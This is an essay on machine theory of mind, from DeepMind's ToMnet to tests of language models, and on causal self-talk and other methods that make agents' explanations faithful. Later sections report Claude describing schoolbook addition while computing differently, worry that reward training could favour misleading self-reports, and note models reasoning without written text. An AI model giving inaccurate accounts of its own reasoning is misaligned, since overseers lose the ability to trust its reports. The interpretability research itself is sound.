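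### Was the grid too simple?

*New Scientist* covered the work a week after the paper appeared online, in *DeepMind AI is learning to understand the ‘thoughts’ of others* (Revell, 2018). Rabinowitz told Revell that ToMnet could learn how agents differ and "figure out when agents will have false beliefs about the world". He expected machines that understand others to be better at interpreting requests, explaining what they are doing and teaching people. Alan Wagner of the Georgia Tech Research Institute objected that the 11-by-11 grid was too simple to support a claim to have captured theory of mind.

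Wagner's objection is fair if the claim is about human theory of mind. The paper claims less than the headline and describes a rich machine theory of mind as a possible "grand challenge" outside its scope. Rabinowitz's statement about false beliefs is accurate for the agents he tested. His hopes for requests and teaching went well beyond the evidence, because ToMnet had never modelled a person or processed a sentence.

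The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger raised a different objection, described in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and an infant learning the same way would need 175,000 labelled examples a day. This is a strong reason to doubt that children learn as ToMnet does, but Rabinowitz and colleagues were not trying to explain human judgement. The objection matters more for any plan to train a similar system on people, whose behaviour is much harder to collect than that of simulated agents.

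### What counts as theory of mind?

Researchers still disagree about what a machine must do to have a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same kind of computation. They compare the Sally-Anne test to the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its forehead. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot would pass the mirror test without recognising itself. ToMnet has met neither standard, because Rabinowitz and his colleagues compared its predictions with what agents did and left the comparison with human judgements for later.

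In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make another distinction, between predicting what others will do ("literal" theory of mind) and adapting to it ("functional" theory of mind). They had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. One version of Llama 2 predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time, but scored 0.86 points per round less than perfect play, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. If it had acted on its own predictions, the gap would have been only 0.12 points. ToMnet's abilities are purely literal, because it never has to act.

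Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines machine theory of mind as learning a mapping from agents to models. Each model maps a situation to "insights" about the agent, such as its intention or emotional state. ToMnet fits this definition well because its character net turns an agent into an embedding, which the prediction net uses to make several predictions for a given maze. It falls short of several of Cuzzolin's eight further principles, including that a machine should keep learning throughout its life, seek out evidence when unsure and handle beliefs about beliefs. ToMnet's weights are fixed after training, it only observes agents, and those agents have no beliefs about one another.

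### Tests of language models

Language models do well on the classic tests. In one study that Hu and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. But such models have often failed after trivial changes to the wording, and their training data may have included similar stories. Newer tests therefore require them to use what they infer about others.

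Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had pairs of models try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, a chef and a gardener might have to choose among "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "music". If each knows the other's job, "herbs" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows the other's job, both should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, "music" is the only neutral option. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two situations, but struggled in the third unless prompted to think about what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded only 20–30% of the time in the second situation. They were mainly small, so their failures reveal little about the best systems.

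The gap between predicting and acting also seems to be narrowing. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models from 2025 with 251 people in two strategy games. In one, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, or 27.8 when the prompt made it predict its opponent's choice before making its own. GPT-5 did about as well as people without such a prompt. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, it adjusted how deeply it reasoned to suit each opponent and outperformed them. So the failures that Riemer and colleagues found in older models are not a fixed limit of language models.

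Good scores don't show how the models achieve them. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes work on theory of mind in language models as "almost entirely behavioral". The paper is one of the exceptions and examines how models internally keep a character's belief separate from reality.

### ToMnet's successors

A smaller line of research still follows ToMnet in learning from movements instead of text. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network to help agents cooperate, a step that Rabinowitz and colleagues had left for later. In the cooking game Overcooked, the network infers what a partner intends to do next, such as pick up an onion. But *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), which treats ToMnet as an early example of deep learning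 for theory of mind, warns that these methods may solve the tasks through shortcuts.

A user cannot pick out one belief in ToMnet's embeddings, change it and see what the agent would do instead. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* with a network that has separate, labelled outputs for an agent's desires and beliefs. The network must predict the agent's destination from these outputs and the agent's current path. They tested it on simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 places, some of which a pedestrian might wrongly believe to be closed.

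With half the path visible and patterns of false belief it had not seen in training, the network predicted the right destination 34% of the time. A version with the same training but no such restriction was right 28% of the time. Editing the desires also worked well, and replacing a wish to attend class with a wish for food shifted the predictions towards places to eat. The network did less well with beliefs. Marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict it, but the network was poor at detecting which places a pedestrian believed to be closed, and removing the belief output barely changed its accuracy. Its training also relied on the simulation's record of what each pedestrian believed, the kind of information that Rabinowitz and colleagues expected to be scarce outside a simulation.

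## How did he propose that an AI agent should explain itself?

Rabinowitz proposed that an agent should report its beliefs in messages to itself and be trained to depend on them. ToMnet had predicted agents' beliefs from outside, but those agents' own reports had no effect on what they did. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) tried to give such reports an effect in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*. The three contributed equally and published the work at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Their method, causal self-talk (CST), worked in a simple simulated world, but they always wiped the agent's memory before testing whether it would follow an altered message.

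### Five requirements

Researchers had invented many ways to explain AI systems, but most developers did not use them. Roy and colleagues thought this was because the methods usually limited what a system could do, or produced explanations that nobody could trust. In their view, explaining a system means building a simpler model of it, and a good method should be:

- Grounded: the explanation uses terms that people understand.
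- Flexible: it can take many forms, such as categories or sentences, and suits many kinds of system.
- Minimally interfering: it has little effect on how the system trains and performs.
- Scalable: it is easy to apply to a network of any size.
- Faithful: it accurately describes the system. Ideally, people can check this by changing the explanation and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes to match.

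They argued that every existing approach failed at least one of these.

| Approach | Main problems, according to Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Leave the network as it is | People cannot read its internal states |
| Estimate which parts of the input affected the output | Explanations take only one form, and some methods are unfaithful |
| Build the network around human concepts | This restricts the network and requires suitable knowledge or data |
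| Reverse-engineer the trained network | This takes too much human labour, and the results are hard to express in familiar terms |
| Train a decoder to translate internal states | The network may not use the information that the decoder reports |

### How much labour does reverse engineering take?

Researchers call the detailed reverse engineering of neural networks mechanistic interpretability. Rabinowitz knew this kind of work well, since his 2018 study of single directions involved removing units from networks to see what would stop working. Roy and colleagues objected that explaining a few units or circuits (groups of units that perform a task together) in a single network often took many hours.

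The objection still held in 2025. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Understanding them took "a few hours of human effort" even for prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely, a goal that still seemed a long way off.

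AI systems can now do much of this work. *MechRL* (2026) trained an agent that could find circuits for new behaviours without starting from scratch each time. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, automated the next step, working out what each part of a circuit does. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of circuits from six tasks that people had already analysed, and let it design its own experiments. Its explanations were often close to the published ones, though not consistently as good.

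But explanations that are easy to produce also need checking. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised the published answer to at least one task. The human answers weren't fully reliable either. Researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous word, but it attended most to that word in only 42% of 150 examples.

Researchers also disagree about how much remains to be explained. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron responses he examined in one language model had a single main function. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both could be right, because knowing what a unit responds to is much easier than knowing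 how billions of connections combine to produce an answer. The human labour involved in reverse engineering is therefore a weaker objection to it than it was in 2022, but the method still cannot fully explain a large model.

### Why a decoder is not enough

Roy and colleagues preferred decoders to the other existing approaches. A decoder can translate an agent's memory into almost any form, and it can be trained without affecting the agent. But it shows only that the memory contains certain information, not that the agent uses it. For example, an agent's memory might record which room an object is in, while the agent searches the nearest room first. The decoder would report the right room, but this would not explain why the agent chose where to search.

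They therefore distinguished two kinds of faithfulness. A report is correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour is consistent with it, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the behaviour to match. An ordinary decoder's report cannot be causally faithful, because nothing in the agent depends on it.

The obvious remedy is to feed the report back to the agent as an extra input. The agent then updates its memory like this:

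mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

Here m is the memory, x is what the agent observes, z is the report and f is the network that combines them. A change to z can now affect what the agent does next. But the decoder produced z from m, so the agent already has that information and can learn to ignore z. Roy and colleagues compared this to a conversation in which the speaker and the listener are the same, so the message contains nothing new to the listener.

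### Resetting the memory

CST makes the message useful by giving it to an earlier version of the agent, which knows less. During training, it works as follows:

1. At time t, the agent produces a message zₜ from its current memory.
2. The training program replaces that memory with mₛ, the agent's memory from an earlier time s in the same episode.
3. The agent combines the old memory with the message and its next observation, giving a new memory: m′ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₛ).
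4. The agent chooses its next action from m′ₜ₊₁.

The agent can recover what it learned between s and t only from the message and from what it can observe at that moment. It therefore has to write informative messages and learn to use them.

The three variants of CST differ in what training asks the agent to achieve after a reset:

- CST-RL uses reward. The resets happen while the agent is acting, with a 3% chance at each step in the experiments, and reinforcement learning favours messages that help the agent earn more afterwards.
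- CST-MR uses memory reconstruction. It works on recorded episodes and penalises the squared distance between the memory rebuilt from the message and the real one, ‖m′ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖².
- CST-PD uses policy distillation, in which one policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns to imitate another. It also works on recordings, and penalises differences between the action probabilities that the agent would have after a reset and those it really had, over a series of steps.

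CST-RL is simple to set up but needs extra experience in the environment, because the agent must act on its altered memory. The other two can reuse episodes the agent has already generated.

### One trial of DaxDucks

Roy and colleagues tested CST in a simulated indoor space with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Each outer room contained an identical-looking duck with one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent began each trial in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." It could read a duck's tag by entering the room and looking straight at the duck. Touching any duck ended the trial, and touching the right one earned a reward. Before the next trial, the tags had a 0.1 probability of being reshuffled among the ducks. An agent therefore did best if it remembered where the tags were but updated that memory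 when it found evidence of a shuffle.

Suppose the agent has just found the gavagai duck in the blue room, and the next instruction is to collect a gavagai again. Its memory and its message both record that the duck is in the blue room, so it can go straight there without using the message. If the training program resets the memory to the start of the episode, before the agent had read any tags, the agent needs the message to avoid searching every room. A researcher can then test the agent by replacing the message with one that places the gavagai duck in the red room. If the message is causally faithful, the agent will go to the red room.

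The messages either gave a room for each of the four tags or described only the instructed tag in a sentence, such as "The gavagai is in the blue room." Training compared both kinds of message with the ducks' true locations. The agent could not know about a shuffle before seeing evidence of it, so it could at best report what its past observations suggested.

### Results and steering

To measure causal faithfulness, the researchers began each trial by inserting a message saying that the duck in the agent's instructions was in a particular room, which they chose at random. They then recorded whether the agent went to that room next. An agent that ignored the message would go there about a quarter of the time.

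With the four-tag messages, ordinary decoders showed no causal faithfulness, and feeding the report back in barely improved it. All three CST variants were much more causally faithful, but their correlational faithfulness was about the same as the decoders', so a researcher who only compared reports with behaviour would have missed the difference.

Results were weaker with sentences, perhaps because each sentence covered only one tag. CST-RL still worked best and CST-PD had a moderate effect, but CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make its messages faithful. Each method's average came from one to ten training runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

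The researchers also used messages to steer the agent. They shuffled the tags before every trial, which would normally force the agent to search again, and inserted a message with the correct location. Agents trained with CST could use the message to earn more reward, and CST-RL again worked best. This suggests that people could guide an agent by editing its beliefs in terms they understand.

### What the experiment leaves open

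Roy and colleagues always reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode, and had to do so when they inserted an altered message. They showed that an agent with an empty memory will follow its message. But an agent with its memory intact might still rely on that memory and ignore the message, as in the blue-room example. The message can therefore adequately replace the agent's memory in this task, but it may not determine how the agent behaves in normal use.

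Resetting to the start also means the message must contain everything the agent needs to know. This is easy with four ducks but unrealistic in a complex world. Roy and colleagues suggested resetting to more recent memories, so that a message need only contain what has changed since, but they did not test this.

They were also cautious about CST-RL's success, because accurate messages earn the most reward in DaxDucks but misleading ones might earn more in other tasks. They thought CST-PD might be safer because it trains the message to reproduce the agent's actual behaviour. They did not test CST where labelled data are scarce or in situations unlike those in training. The agents also reported only beliefs, while a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might include goals and plans.

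### Explanations as lessons

Rabinowitz also worked on using explanations to teach agents. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), on which he was ninth of eleven authors, was presented at a conference in 2022. In this work, agents had to find the odd one out among four objects. For instance, one might be green and the other three purple, while every texture and size was shared by two objects. An agent had to compare all four objects to find the right one.

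During training, the environment supplied two kinds of explanation. One described the relevant properties of an object before the agent chose, and the other explained afterwards why its choice was right or wrong. The agent learned to predict these explanations as an extra task and did not receive any when tested. Agents trained this way solved the task over 90% of the time in both two- and three-dimensional environments. Agents trained without explanations partly learned the two-dimensional version but performed close to chance in three dimensions.

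Explanations also influenced which rule an agent learned. In another experiment, the correct object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three to earn the reward. When the researchers later separated these features, agents that had learned to explain their choices by one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, while agents without explanations favoured colour.

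The results don't show that an agent's explanation causes its choice, because the explanations were an extra output, like a decoder's. Supplying explanations as inputs instead did not help, probably because agents can easily ignore inputs. CST's memory reset addresses this problem by removing the information that would let an agent do without the input.

### Do language models mean what they write?

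Language models can explain themselves fluently, but their explanations may not match how they reached their answers. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic found that it had actually combined two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

Such explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But this is evidence only that the explanations correlate with behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested for a causal effect by combining the prompt from one decision with the written reasoning from another. Changing the reasoning substantially affected the model's decision,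 though less so when the model already strongly preferred an action. This reasoning therefore partly drives behaviour, unlike a decoder's output.

A method similar to CST can strengthen that connection. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer using only their own written reasoning, without access to the original question. Training raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 19.6% to 57.1%. Across several tests, the models scored on average only 3–4 percentage points below similar models without this restriction. Corrupting their reasoning also did more damage, which suggests they relied on it more. This is good evidence that the idea behind CST can work beyond small agents in simulated rooms.

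The need for such methods may be growing. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model can work out internally, the less it needs its own text, just as Rabinowitz's agents had little use for a message that repeated what they already remembered. Training could force a model to rely on its text by withholding other information, but in harder tasks this might lower accuracy by more than a few points.
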